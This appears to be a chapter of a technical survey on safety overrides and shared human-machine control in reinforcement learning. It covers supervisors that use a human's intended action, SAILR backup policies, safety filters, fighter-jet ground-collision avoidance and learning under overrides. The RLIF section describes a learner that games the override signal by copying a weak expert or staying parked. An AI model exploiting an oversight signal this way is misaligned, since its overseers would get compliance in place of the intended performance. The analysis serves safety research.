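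The software's estimates have no error in the sense used so far. If cars turned towards the farm at random, the average return really would be 4, and more data of that kind would only confirm it. The policy improvement theorem doesn't apply because its states must include everything that matters, and the address is missing. A margin above 1 would have blocked this override, but a margin based on estimation error would be zero. (The all-goals rule of McMahan and colleagues would also have left the driver in control.)

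The driver's turn towards the farm is evidence about the address, because she would be unlikely to go that way if the customer were at the mill. A gate that takes her proposed action as an input should use the value of the turn given that she proposed it. If it uses only the value of turning towards the farm in general, it leaves this evidence out.

Suppose she picks the right place with probability r, whichever address is correct. Once she proposes the farm, the probability that the customer is there is r, and going there is worth 10r − 2(1−r) = 12r − 2. This is more than waiting is worth if r is above 7/12. If r is below 5/12, she is wrong so often that the software should drive to the other place.

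| r | Driver alone | Software, ignoring her proposal | Software, using her proposal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Lets her drive |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5 | 7.6 | Lets her drive |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Waits |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 7.6 | Drives to the other place |

Her proposal is worthless only near r = ½. A driver who is usually wrong is as informative as one who is usually right.

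### Rules that take the intended action as an input

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, develop this idea for a doctor who chooses between two treatments. Let L be the patient's recorded data, A the treatment the doctor intends, and Y^a the outcome if the patient gets treatment a. An ordinary optimal rule picks the treatment with the best average outcome given L. Theirs also uses the intention:

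$$g(a', l) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[Y^a \mid A = a',\, L = l\big].$$

They call this rule "superoptimal" because on average it does at least as well as the best rule that uses L alone. It picks the best treatment for each group of patients for whom the doctor intends the same treatment, so a rule that ignores the doctor's intention can't beat it. It also does at least as well as the doctor, because always following the doctor's intention is one of the available rules.

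With two treatments, the rule compares two averages. Suppose the doctor intends surgery. Her intention should stand if similar patients do at least as well on average when doctors choose the treatment as when all of them get medication. Both policies give medication to the patients for whom doctors intend it, so any difference between the averages must come from the patients for whom doctors intend surgery.

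For each kind of patient, the doctor then gets one of three instructions: follow the ordinary optimal rule, follow your own intention, or do the opposite of what you intend. Stensrud and colleagues illustrate the third with a historical case. In the 19th century, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women died more often of childbed fever when doctors, expecting complications, sent them to elite teaching wards. Physicians there often came straight from autopsies to operate with unwashed hands. Until someone discovered this, the best rule would have been to send those women elsewhere.

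Knowing the doctor's intention helps only if it reflects something the records leave out. If she decides from the recorded data alone, perhaps with some random variation, her intention adds nothing and the two rules are identical. Analysts often justify an optimal rule by assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. As Stensrud and colleagues point out, a doctor who overrides the rule because she sees things the data lack is denying that assumption. If she is right, the rule is no longer guaranteed to match her performance.

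Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove similar results for repeated decisions. Their program knows exactly how the environment works but can't observe everything the human can see. Giving the program the human's intended actions as an extra input never makes its best policy worse. It doesn't make that policy better either if the human's choices depend only on what the program also observes.

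In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a drug. She knows the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and economic circumstances, while the program receives only the corticosteroid level. She uses the extra information so badly that her results are worse than choosing at random. The program alone does no better than random, despite its perfect model. When it also receives her intended decision, it outperforms either one alone, because her decision carries information about the patient's mood and circumstances. She is like the driver with r = 0.2.

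### Where the values come from

To use such a rule, the supervisor has to know the value of each action for each intention. Recordings show only what happened when people did what they intended. A randomised trial can show what happens when someone replaces the action.

Suppose recordings show that the delivery driver goes to the farm on half her trips and earns 10 on them. A trial that sends cars to the farm at random finds an average of 4. The trial's average mixes trips on which she would have chosen the farm with trips on which she would have chosen the mill, so 4 = ½ × 10 + ½ × x, and x = −2. This is what going to the farm is worth when she intends the mill, although nobody ever asked her intention during the trial. Stensrud and colleagues' general formula is

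$$\mathbb{E}[Y^a \mid A=a', L] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^a \mid L] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L]\;P(A=a\mid L)}{P(A=a' \mid L)} \qquad (a \neq a').$$

The formula requires an action to have the same outcome whether the person chose it or the rule imposed it ("consistency"). Among cases with the same recorded data L, people must sometimes choose each action ("positivity"). The average outcome of each action given L must also be known, from a trial on the same population or another source. There must be exactly two actions, because a third would leave one equation with two unknowns. A trial that records people's intended actions before randomising them can handle more than two, because it directly measures outcomes for each combination of intended and assigned action.

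Finally, people must keep forming their intentions as they did in the recordings. If the driver with r = 0.2 gets a better map and her r rises to 0.8, software that still reverses her choices will earn 0.4, while she would earn 7.6 alone.

The formula can also magnify errors because it divides by the probability of the intention. Stensrud and colleagues apply their method to 13,011 patients from 48 British hospitals. Doctors admitted 10,478 of them to intensive care within four hours, leaving about 19% who were not admitted in that time. If we ignore differences in the recorded data, an error of 2 percentage points in the estimated survival under "admit everyone" would become an error of about 10 points for the patients whom doctors would not admit.

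They had no trial, so they used bed occupancy as a substitute for random assignment. A full unit makes prompt admission less likely, and they assume that it affects survival in no other way. Their estimates of seven-day survival were:

| Who decides | Survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 0.86 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Best rule from recorded data | 0.93 | 0.40–1.00 |
| Rule that also uses the doctor's intention | 0.97 | 0.77–1.00 |
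| Rule that uses intention and bed occupancy | 0.98 | 0.77–1.00 |

Bed occupancy helps in the last row because it affects what a doctor's intention indicates about the patient. A doctor who wants to admit a patient on a crowded day probably thinks the case is severe. The rules were estimated on one part of the data and evaluated on the rest, in a 60–40 split, to keep the selection effect out of the results.

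All three intervals for the rules include 0.86, so the data don't show that any of them would save lives. The guarantee applies only to the true best rule, and Stensrud and colleagues warn that a rule estimated from limited data can do worse than the doctors.

Sometimes the data are sufficient to decide whether to override one intention but not another. In a reanalysis of a vitamin A trial in Sumatra, some villages received supplements and others had no access to them. Among children who would take the supplement when offered, it raised one-year survival by about 0.3 percentage points. For children who wouldn't take it, the data are consistent with anything from a large harm to a small benefit. A supervisor with these data could accept the first group's intention to take the supplement but would have no sound basis for overriding the second group's intention not to.

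### Intentions over several decisions

When decisions repeat, the simplest approach is to treat the human's intended action as part of the state and plan as usual. Zhang and Bareinboim show that this works if the hidden factors at each step affect only the human's choice, the reward and the next observed state. If they also affect the current observed state, the latest state and intention may not be enough to plan with, because earlier intentions can also be informative.

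Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out a practical difficulty in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*: once an algorithm makes the decisions, a doctor has little reason to work out what she would have done. Her answers may also become unreliable after the algorithm has repeatedly contradicted her.

Their solution is to transfer control only once. The doctor decides until a switching time, and the algorithm decides from then on. The switching time can depend on the patient's history and on what the doctor intends at that moment. After the switch, the algorithm uses the doctor's earlier choices as data but receives no new ones.

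The best rule of this kind does at least as well as the doctor alone and at least as well as the best algorithm that uses only recorded data. This is again because both are special cases, in which the switch never happens or happens at the start. The single handover also avoids the problem at the short road, because the supervisor does continue to the end.

Such a rule suits cases in which the person's private information matters most at the beginning. A doctor meeting a patient may notice frailty or subtle symptoms that no database contains, while later test results add more of the relevant facts to the record. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of computer-chosen doses of blood thinners. For 79% of the patients in the computer group, doctors chose the dose during the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for them to trust it. The computer group's clotting measurements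 were closer to target than those of patients whose doctors chose every dose. The trial had no group whose doses the computer chose from the first day, so it can't show whether the doctors' early decisions helped.

If the doctor keeps noticing unrecorded things after the switch, the rule does not use that information. A rule that used her intention at every step would do at least as well in principle, but it needs data on what she would intend after the algorithm has already overruled her.

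Even the single switch needs unusual data. A trial and a set of recordings were enough for one decision, but they are not enough for several, because the trial randomises every decision and the recordings contain only the doctor's decisions. Neither includes, for example, patients whose doctor made the first two decisions and whose third was random. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose a trial in which patients start under ordinary care and enter the randomised part at randomly chosen times. With two treatments and five decisions, this trial has 63 possible paths instead of the usual 32, even before patients are divided by their recorded data.

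## What does it cost to choose the safer action?

A rule that chooses actions by safety can lower return by any amount, because it guarantees a limit on harm but not on lost return. The loss depends on how often the rule blocks actions that a good policy would take. If the rule blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which no policy can rule out harm, there is no loss compared with the best policy that never causes harm.

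### The price of a lower risk

Suppose the driver behind the lorry earns 10 points for overtaking and 6 for following, and a crash earns nothing.

| Action | Probability of a crash | Return without a crash | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2% | 10 | 9.8 |
| Follow | 0.5% | 6 | 5.97 |

She can overtake under a rule that ranks actions by return, but must follow under one that ranks them by harm. The safety override lowers the probability of a crash by 1.5 percentage points and the return by 3.83 points, so it gives up about 255 points of return for each crash avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a crash is, but the table counts a crash only as a trip that earns nothing.

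One option is to include the price of a crash in the reward. Xue and colleagues subtract a weight k times the harm from the reward and apply their value-based gate to the result. With no margin, and with H for the probability of harm, their guarantee becomes

$$H(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \;\le\; H(\pi_{\text{sup}}) + \frac{J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}})}{k}.$$

The last term allows more harm as the return rises. If k is 255 and the mixed policy's return is 20 points higher than the supervisor's, its probability of a crash can be about 8 percentage points higher. A designer who wants a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the return has to rank actions by harm alone.

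### How SAILR chooses when to override

Wagener and colleagues rank actions this way in a method called SAILR. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe, and that a machine that enters one stays there and earns nothing more. Elsewhere it earns between 0 and 1 point per step. The method has four parts:

1. The designer picks a backup policy that is reliably safe from the starting states, such as braking to a stop. It doesn't have to earn much.
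2. The safety value of an action is the estimated probability of harm if the machine takes that action now and the backup policy acts from then on.
3. The safety advantage is this value minus the average safety value of the backup policy's own action. If it exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.
4. The learning program trains on a substitute task, in which an overridden action ends the episode with a penalty.

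A crash at step t is weighted by γ^t. The weighted probabilities of crashing at each step add up to the probability of crashing on a trip that has a 1−γ chance of ending after each step.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction. If it brakes now, the probability of harm is 1%. If it speeds up for one step and the backup policy brakes afterwards, the probability is 3%. The safety advantage of speeding up is 0.02, so a supervisor with a threshold of 0.01 overrides the action.

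The rule uses the difference in risk because a high level of risk does not always mean the backup policy would be safer. On a sheet of ice, a crash might be 60% likely whatever the car does. A rule that intervened whenever the risk exceeded 5% would give the backup policy control for no benefit, while SAILR would leave the learning program in control.

If the safety values are exact and η is 0, every action the machine carries out has an average risk no higher than the backup policy's. The performance difference lemma, applied to harm instead of return, then implies that the probability of harm over the whole trip is no higher than if the backup policy had acted from the start.

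This guarantee does not protect the base policy, for the same reason as in the short road example. Suppose a skilled driver could steer round a fallen tree with a 0.1% risk of a crash, while the backup policy can only brake, with a 1% risk. If the driver began to swerve and the backup policy then braked, the risk would be 5%. The rule therefore flags the swerve and has the backup policy brake instead, which raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

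### How small risks add up

The safety values are usually estimates, so Wagener and colleagues state how accurate they must be. Each estimate $\bar Q$ must lie between 0 and γ and satisfy

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{Q}(s',\text{backup})\big],$$

where c is 1 on the step when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. An estimate may therefore fall below the risk that the estimates for the next state imply, but by no more than σ. If σ is 0, the estimates never understate the risk under the backup policy. With overrides in place, the probability of harm is at most

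$$\bar{Q}(\text{start},\text{backup}) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points. Errors of up to 0.001 in otherwise exact estimates make σ about 0.002, which can add another 20 percentage points. As with the margin in the value-based gate, small allowances at each step add up over a long trip.

A designer with several backup policies can take the lowest of their risk estimates for each action and have the backup policy choose the action for which that minimum is smallest. This is the safety counterpart of generalised policy improvement, and it needs no more slack than the worst of the original estimates.

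### The substitute task

When an override happens, the backup policy brings the machine to safety, but the learning program's data end with the overridden action and a penalty of 1 point. Any ordinary learning method can train on these data. An optimal policy for this substitute task never triggers an override, as long as every state with an action that would trigger one also has an action that would not. Wagener and colleagues call an override rule that meets this condition "partial".

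Their own rule meets this condition whenever η is at least 0, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy's average. (A backup policy with actions that the learning program lacks, such as an external kill switch, needs a separate check.)

A version of their counterexample shows why the condition matters. Suppose a program earns 1 point for turning into a lane where the only possible action is to drive off a cliff. The override at the cliff edge subtracts 1 point one step later, which counts as 0.99 with γ = 0.99. Turning in therefore earns 0.01 and staying out earns 0, so the best policy in the substitute task turns in. Without the override, that policy drives off the cliff every time. A larger penalty would fix this case, but in a longer lane the penalty would come later and count for less. Very large penalties also make learning less stable.

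### What the two guarantees allow

After training, the program acts without overrides. Suppose its return in the substitute task is within ε of the best possible. For any comparison policy, let P be the probability that the rule would override it at some point on a trip, with later overrides discounted in the same way as later crashes. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{comparison}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \;\le\; \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

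$$H(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \;\le\; H(\pi_{\text{backup}}) + \varepsilon.$$

The second line assumes exact safety values and a threshold of 0. Otherwise, the backup policy's estimated risk replaces its true risk, and (σ+η)/(1−γ) is added.

The first guarantee follows from what the comparison policy would earn in the substitute task. With probability P it would lose the 1-point penalty and all its later rewards, which are worth at most 1/(1−γ). The learned policy earns at least as much in the substitute task as the comparison policy does, minus ε. It earns no less in the real task, which has no penalties and does not stop at a flagged action. The shortfall is therefore at most (1 + 1/(1−γ))P + ε, and Wagener and colleagues round this up to the printed bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, the limits are as follows, on returns of up to 100:

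| Probability P of overriding the comparison policy | Loss allowed by the printed bound | Loss allowed before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50.5 |

The guarantee holds for every comparison policy, and the policy with the highest return doesn't always give the highest guarantee. A bold policy that earns 95 points with P = 0.5 guarantees only 44.5, even with the tighter bound, while a cautious one that earns 80 with P = 0.01 guarantees about 79.

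For the second guarantee, the learned policy can cause harm in two ways. It may cause harm without ever choosing a flagged action. Overrides would not have changed such a trip, so the limit on harm with overrides covers it. Or it may choose a flagged action before causing harm. The policy loses a point in the substitute task on each trip where it chooses a flagged action, so a policy within ε of the best can do this with probability at most ε.

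The second guarantee is very demanding because it uses the same ε as both an amount of return and a probability. A program that falls 0.5 points short of the best return, out of a possible 100, has learned its task almost perfectly, yet its probability of harm may be 50 percentage points above the backup policy's. A penalty of 100 points instead of 1 would reduce the possible excess to half a percentage point but raise the limit on lost return from 101P to 200P.

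### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first was a point rewarded for moving fast around a circle of radius 5. It had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre horizontally, which put two thirds of the circle out of bounds. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop. The safety values came either from neural networks trained on 10 million examples or from simulating the braking with a model of the robot. One version of the model had half the robot's true mass.

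The second robot was the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that earned reward for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. One override rule predicted this height one step ahead and used a slightly narrower range as a safety margin. Another used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead.

The SAILR paper compares SAILR with three methods that limit expected harm during learning. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) applies the limit at each update. A primal-dual method penalizes harm and increases the penalty while harm is above the limit. The third method adds a filter to the primal-dual method to block actions if they are unsafe according to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

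Over ten runs with the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns, safer final policies and fewer training violations than the other methods. Over eight runs with the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the other methods, and its final return was comparable to CPO's.

The one-step rule for the half-cheetah had no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once the overrides stopped. Wagener and colleagues suggest that this rule was not partial, because by the time the height is one step from leaving its range, there may be no action that keeps it inside, and so no alternative for the program to learn. The planner looked further ahead, so it could intervene while alternatives remained, and the policies learned with it were consistently safe.

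The theorem does not fully explain these results. The threshold was 0.08 for the point robot's networks and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planner. With γ = 0.99, these thresholds add 8 and 20 to a limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The results also depended on a cost that rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary, so that overrides began early. When the point robot's cost was simply 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, only the version with an accurate model trained safely and achieved a high return. With the wrong mass, violations accumulated and learning became unstable.

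### When a safety override costs nothing

The bound on lost return is 0 if P is 0. Wagener and colleagues point out that P is 0 when the comparison policy never causes harm, the backup policy minimises the probability of harm, the safety values are exact and the threshold is 0. Every action the comparison policy takes then has zero risk if the backup policy takes over next, so the rule never overrides it.

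*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for "safety filters", engineers' term for overrides that block unsafe actions. The paper starts with the set of all states from which some policy can avoid harm forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and lets every safe action through unchanged.

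Suppose a car is heading for a barrier at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the filter checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 45 metres from the barrier, it can keep its speed, because it will still have 43 metres at the next check. At 41 metres it must brake, because at full speed it would have only 39 metres left by the next check.

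The proof compares two choices. A learning program under the filter can propose any action a, and the machine carries out f(s,a), the filter's output. A program that obeys the safety limit by itself can choose only from the safe actions. But the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so for any value function V,

$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,f(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\} \;=\; \max_{a\text{ safe}}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

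In both tasks, the next state s′ depends on the action carried out, so the optimal values are the same. A policy within ε of the best return under the filter is also within ε of the best return possible without ever causing harm. Learning methods that converge on ordinary tasks also converge on the filtered one under the same conditions, because the filter is effectively part of the program's environment.

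This yardstick is the best policy with zero risk, which may perform far worse than the best policy overall. In the lorry example, both overtaking and following carry some risk of a crash, so no perfect filter exists unless the car has a third option that is safe. In practice, engineers make zero risk achievable by assuming limits on disturbances, such as how slippery the road can get, and the guarantee holds only within those limits.

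The theorem also applies only to policies trained with the filter in place. An existing base policy can lose much of its reward when the filter is added. Suppose the shortest route crosses a closed bridge. A driving program trained without the filter heads for the bridge, stops when the filter intervenes, and tries again on the next step. It earns no reward, although a detour would earn 6. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this kind of back-and-forth, known as "chattering". A program trained with the filter would learn that heading for the bridge earns nothing and would take the detour. Unlike SAILR's learned policy, however, the program trained this way still needs the filter after training.

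### Testing approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with 40 or more sensor readings, too many to calculate the safe set exactly. Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid collisions. The first also used a network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

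In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. The simulation-based filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The network-based filter had some because its estimates contained errors, but it had fewer than CPO or an unfiltered program whose episodes ended at each violation.

Safety did not lower the final return in either task. In the first task, both filtered programs matched the unfiltered one, and CPO needed much more training to match them. In the circle task, the program with the simulation-based filter learned faster than the others and reached a significantly higher return, probably because driving fast around the circle often leads to the wall and the filter prevented many wasted attempts.

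The violation counts cover 100,000 steps of training on the first task and 150,000 on the second. They leave out the fallback policy's own training, which took 2 million simulated steps and presumably included many collisions. The same filter can serve many tasks if the machine's behaviour and the definition of harm don't change. On a real car, the simulation-based filter would be only as reliable as its model of the car.

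The simulation-based filter is also not quite perfect in the theorem's sense, because it blocks an action when its fallback policy can't stop the car in time, even if a better policy could. The experiments suggest this made little difference in these two tasks.

### What overcautious filters lose

An overcautious filter confines the machine to a smaller set of states than necessary. If it still allows every action that keeps the machine inside that set, the same proof applies, but the best filtered policy is the best policy within the smaller set. The loss in return is exactly the difference between the best returns in the two sets.

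Suppose the most valuable delivery, worth 10 points, is at the end of a lane where the car passes 30 centimetres from a wall. The car can do this without risk, but the filter requires 50 centimetres of clearance. If the best delivery elsewhere is worth 6 points, the filter reduces the score by 4 points, which no amount of training can recover. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive safe filter available.

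### Rules that depend on the route

A different kind of supervisor blocks an action in a state on some visits but not on others, depending on how the machine got there. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a program under such a supervisor can still learn the best policy for the unrestricted task. In a known environment without randomness, it can if and only if the supervisor's rule "covers" the environment, which means that for every state short of the goal and every action there, some permitted sequence of moves reaches the state and then takes the action. This is because the learning methods in question need to keep trying every action in every state.

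Chen's examples use a four-by-four grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The rule "never move right twice in a row" covers the grid, because a program that has just moved right into a square can come back to it from below and then move right. The rule "move right only just after moving down" does not, because no downward move ends in the top row, so the program can never try moving right there.

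A perfect safety filter also fails this condition if it blocks any action, because it blocks that action every time the program visits the same state. The program can then learn the best safe policy but generally not the best unrestricted one.

Chen's condition concerns what the program can learn, not how much reward it gets while the rule applies. The second rule fails the condition but still permits a shortest route of six moves (down, right, down, right, down, right). If the goal were at the top right, the first rule would still meet the condition, but the shortest permitted route would take five moves instead of three.

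### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's F-16 and F-35 fighters have a safety override called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. When the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Aviation Today (2018) reports that the system takes over only when the pilot no longer has time to react, and then returns control to the pilot.

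This resembles a filter that intervenes only when it must, but the designers put other goals ahead of preventing every crash. According to the FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction*, the most important requirement is "Do No Harm", meaning that the system must not make safety worse. For example, it switches itself off if it can't verify the sensor readings of the aircraft's orientation, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. The second requirement, "Do Not Interfere", puts the pilot's mission ahead of the greatest possible safety by keeping the system inactive unless a collision is imminent.

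"Do No Harm" uses the pilot as the baseline, whereas SAILR's guarantee uses the backup policy. "Do No Harm" also leaves the pilot in control under uncertainty, unlike the driving supervisor of Xue and colleagues, which takes over when its value estimates disagree.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one series of flight tests, the team flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries. The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS across its F-16 fleet in 2013. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, often because they have lost consciousness or their sense of direction, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. That would be about 74% of all F-16 fatalities.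 An estimate below 100% fits the system's order of priorities, since a system that switches itself off when its data are doubtful will sometimes be off when the pilot needs it.

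## What does a learning policy learn while it is being overridden?

A learner trained under overrides learns mainly about the states the mixed policy visits. Depending on its learning rule, its value estimates may also include the effects of future overrides. A guarantee for the mixed policy therefore doesn't extend to the learner acting alone, unless the learner no longer triggers any overrides, in which case the two policies are the same.

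Suppose a trip lasts 100 steps and each step on the road earns 1 point. The learner always steers into a ditch at a bend on the eleventh step, and the supervisor overrides it there. The mixed policy earns 100 points with an override rate of only 1%, but the learner alone would earn 10.

The training data from such trips differ from what the learner would experience alone. Eighty-nine of the 100 steps come from a stretch of road it would never reach, and none come from the ditch. If the learner's estimate for its own steering at the bend is too high, the overrides prevent it from having the experience that would correct the estimate.

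### How far the visited states can differ

Xue and colleagues limit this mismatch. Let d_mix and d_base be the discounted shares of time that the mixed policy and the learner alone spend in each state. Then

$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{base}}\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}\lVert \pi_{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1 ,$$

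where β is their override rate weighted by disagreement. That rate caused an error in their return theorem, but it is correct here. Multiplying β by the average disagreement gives exactly the disagreement on the steps with an override, and those are the only steps on which the mixed policy departs from the learner. One departure can change where the car is at every later step, and all the later steps together have γ/(1−γ) times the discount weight of the present one.

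The left-hand side is 0 if both policies spend their time in the same states and 2 if they have no state in common. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. If the supervisor and the learner choose entirely different actions on the overridden steps, the bound reaches 2 at an override rate of about 1% and adds no information at higher rates. In the ditch example, one override in 100 steps separates the two policies for nine tenths of the trip, so the mismatch can be this large.

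The earlier bound on how far overrides can move the return from the base policy's also applies when the learner acts alone. The learner's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the mixed policy's shortfall plus that bound. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 point, and entirely different actions on the overridden steps, the bound stays below 1 point only if fewer than one step in 20,000 is overridden. Xue and colleagues conclude that a training method should reduce overrides as the learner improves.

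### Learning to drive from a weak teacher

They tested their value-based gate in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads and traffic. The student trained on 100 scenes and was tested on another 50. The student earned reward for speed, distance and arriving, and each crash or departure from the lane counted as 1 unit of training cost. The teachers were copies of one driving program saved at different stages of its training, which gave them high, medium and low skill.

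One comparison method was EGPO, in which the teacher takes over when the student's action is unlikely under the teacher's policy. Another was Importance Advising, in which the teacher acts in states where its action values differ widely, because the choice of action matters most there.

With the value-based gate, the student's return levelled off within 200,000 steps whichever teacher it had, and the student outperformed the weaker teachers. The medium and low teachers clearly held back the students of the other two methods. Training costs were also lower with the value-based gate. With a medium teacher, the student had a higher return and a lower training cost than two standard methods that use no teacher, although this comparison presumably leaves out the teacher's own crashes while it was learning. Xue and colleagues published these results as curves averaged over four runs, without a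 table of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

The override rate fell quickly once the student began to drive, but under EGPO it stayed high. A gate based on disagreement keeps overriding the student even after the student has found better behaviour than the teacher's usual behaviour. EGPO did especially badly with a less random teacher, because such a teacher assigns a low probability to almost any action that differs from its own.

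EGPO differs from Xue and colleagues' method in more than its gate, but they also tested a disagreement gate in their own method, and it performed poorly. A disagreement gate did work well in one simple task, balancing a pendulum, where EGPO had the best result. The pendulum task has a one-dimensional action, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's action there was already close to the best one.

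### A penalty for being overridden

To reduce overrides, Xue and colleagues subtract 1 point from the student's reward on the step before each override. The student learns its action values assuming that the mixed policy acts from the next step on, so a manoeuvre that relies on a rescue can receive a high value. The penalty also counteracts this effect.

Suppose a fast line through a bend is worth 10 if the teacher corrects the car at the exit and 0 if nobody does, while a slow line is worth 9.5 either way. With the teacher there, the student learns to prefer the fast line, which will fail once the teacher has gone. A penalty for needing the correction lowers the fast line's value to 9, so the student learns the slow line instead. Removing the penalty clearly changed performance in their tests.

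The same penalty can teach a learner to avoid good actions that the supervisor has misjudged. At the fork in the short-road example, the base policy could earn 10 on the short road, but the supervisor can't manage that road and sends the car down the long one for 6. Suppose a learner can either head for this fork or take a detour worth 5.5. Without a penalty, the learner heads for the fork and earns 6. A penalty of 1 lowers that to 5, so the learner takes the detour instead. It will still take the detour when it acts alone, even though it could then earn 10 on the short road.

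The penalty also falls on the action that brought the car to the fork, so the learner learns to avoid the fork rather than the choice the supervisor objected to. SAILR, whose guarantee does cover a policy deployed alone, penalizes the flagged action.

### Overrides as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task's reward altogether. The learner gets −1 on the step before an override and 0 on every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then trains the learner to avoid overrides.

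Instead of learning to avoid overrides, a policy can learn to copy the expert, as in DAgger, a family of imitation methods in which an expert supplies actions for the states that the learner reaches. Copying works badly when the expert acts badly. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a learner that copies her learns to brake at the last moment, while one that avoids overrides has a reason not to get so close. Learning to avoid overrides relies on the expert being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them.

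It therefore needs a strong assumption about when the expert overrides. The expert follows one policy but may judge actions by the values of a different, better "reference" policy. If the expert's action is worth over δ more than the learner's under those values, the expert overrides with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise the expert overrides with the remaining probability, here 0.05. A safety driver who steps in only to prevent crashes would violate this assumption, and the learner could avoid every override by staying parked.

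Theorem 6.3 of the paper states that a policy that is best at avoiding overrides satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \;\ge\; \max\{J(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\,J(\pi_{\text{sup}})\} - \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where ε is the share of states in which the learned policy acts differently from the expert or from the reference, whichever is larger.

If the reference is the expert's own policy, this follows in the same way as the bound for a value-based gate. The margin is δ, and there is no loss on steps where the learner acts as the expert would. The guarantee holds for the learner acting alone because such a learner doesn't need the overrides.

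The printed theorem can fail if the reference is better than the expert. Suppose that on every step the reference's action earns 1 point, the expert's earns 0.2 and any other earns 0. A learner that copies the expert never does worse than the expert, so it gives no cause for an override and collects the highest possible override reward. But it earns only 0.2 per step, while the theorem guarantees nearly 1 when δ is small. An override signals only that the learner did worse than the expert would have, so this reward gives it no incentive to match the reference.

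In simulation, however, learners did far better than weak experts. The scores below are scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over to make corrections.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF, overrides by value | RLIF, overrides at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
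| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A weak expert may often choose sound individual actions even if it soon falls over, which would explain how a learner could surpass the expert by matching it step by step. The timing of the overrides clearly mattered for the pen and the walker. With the hopper, random overrides still led to a score of 75, though with a spread of 29 between runs, so some of the learning there came from something other than timing. RLIF's advantage over imitation was smaller with strong experts, and with the best walker expert, one variant of HG-DAgger scored 113 against RLIF's 109. Results also got worse as Luo and colleagues made the reference values less accurate.

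In another experiment, a person supervised a real robot arm that learned from camera images. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes including resets, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres on every attempt. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts.

### A program that decides when to ask for help

People get tired, react late and step in when they don't need to. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan therefore let a separate program, the gating agent, decide when to call the person in, for four steps at a time. The person then says whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of driving went better than the previous one.

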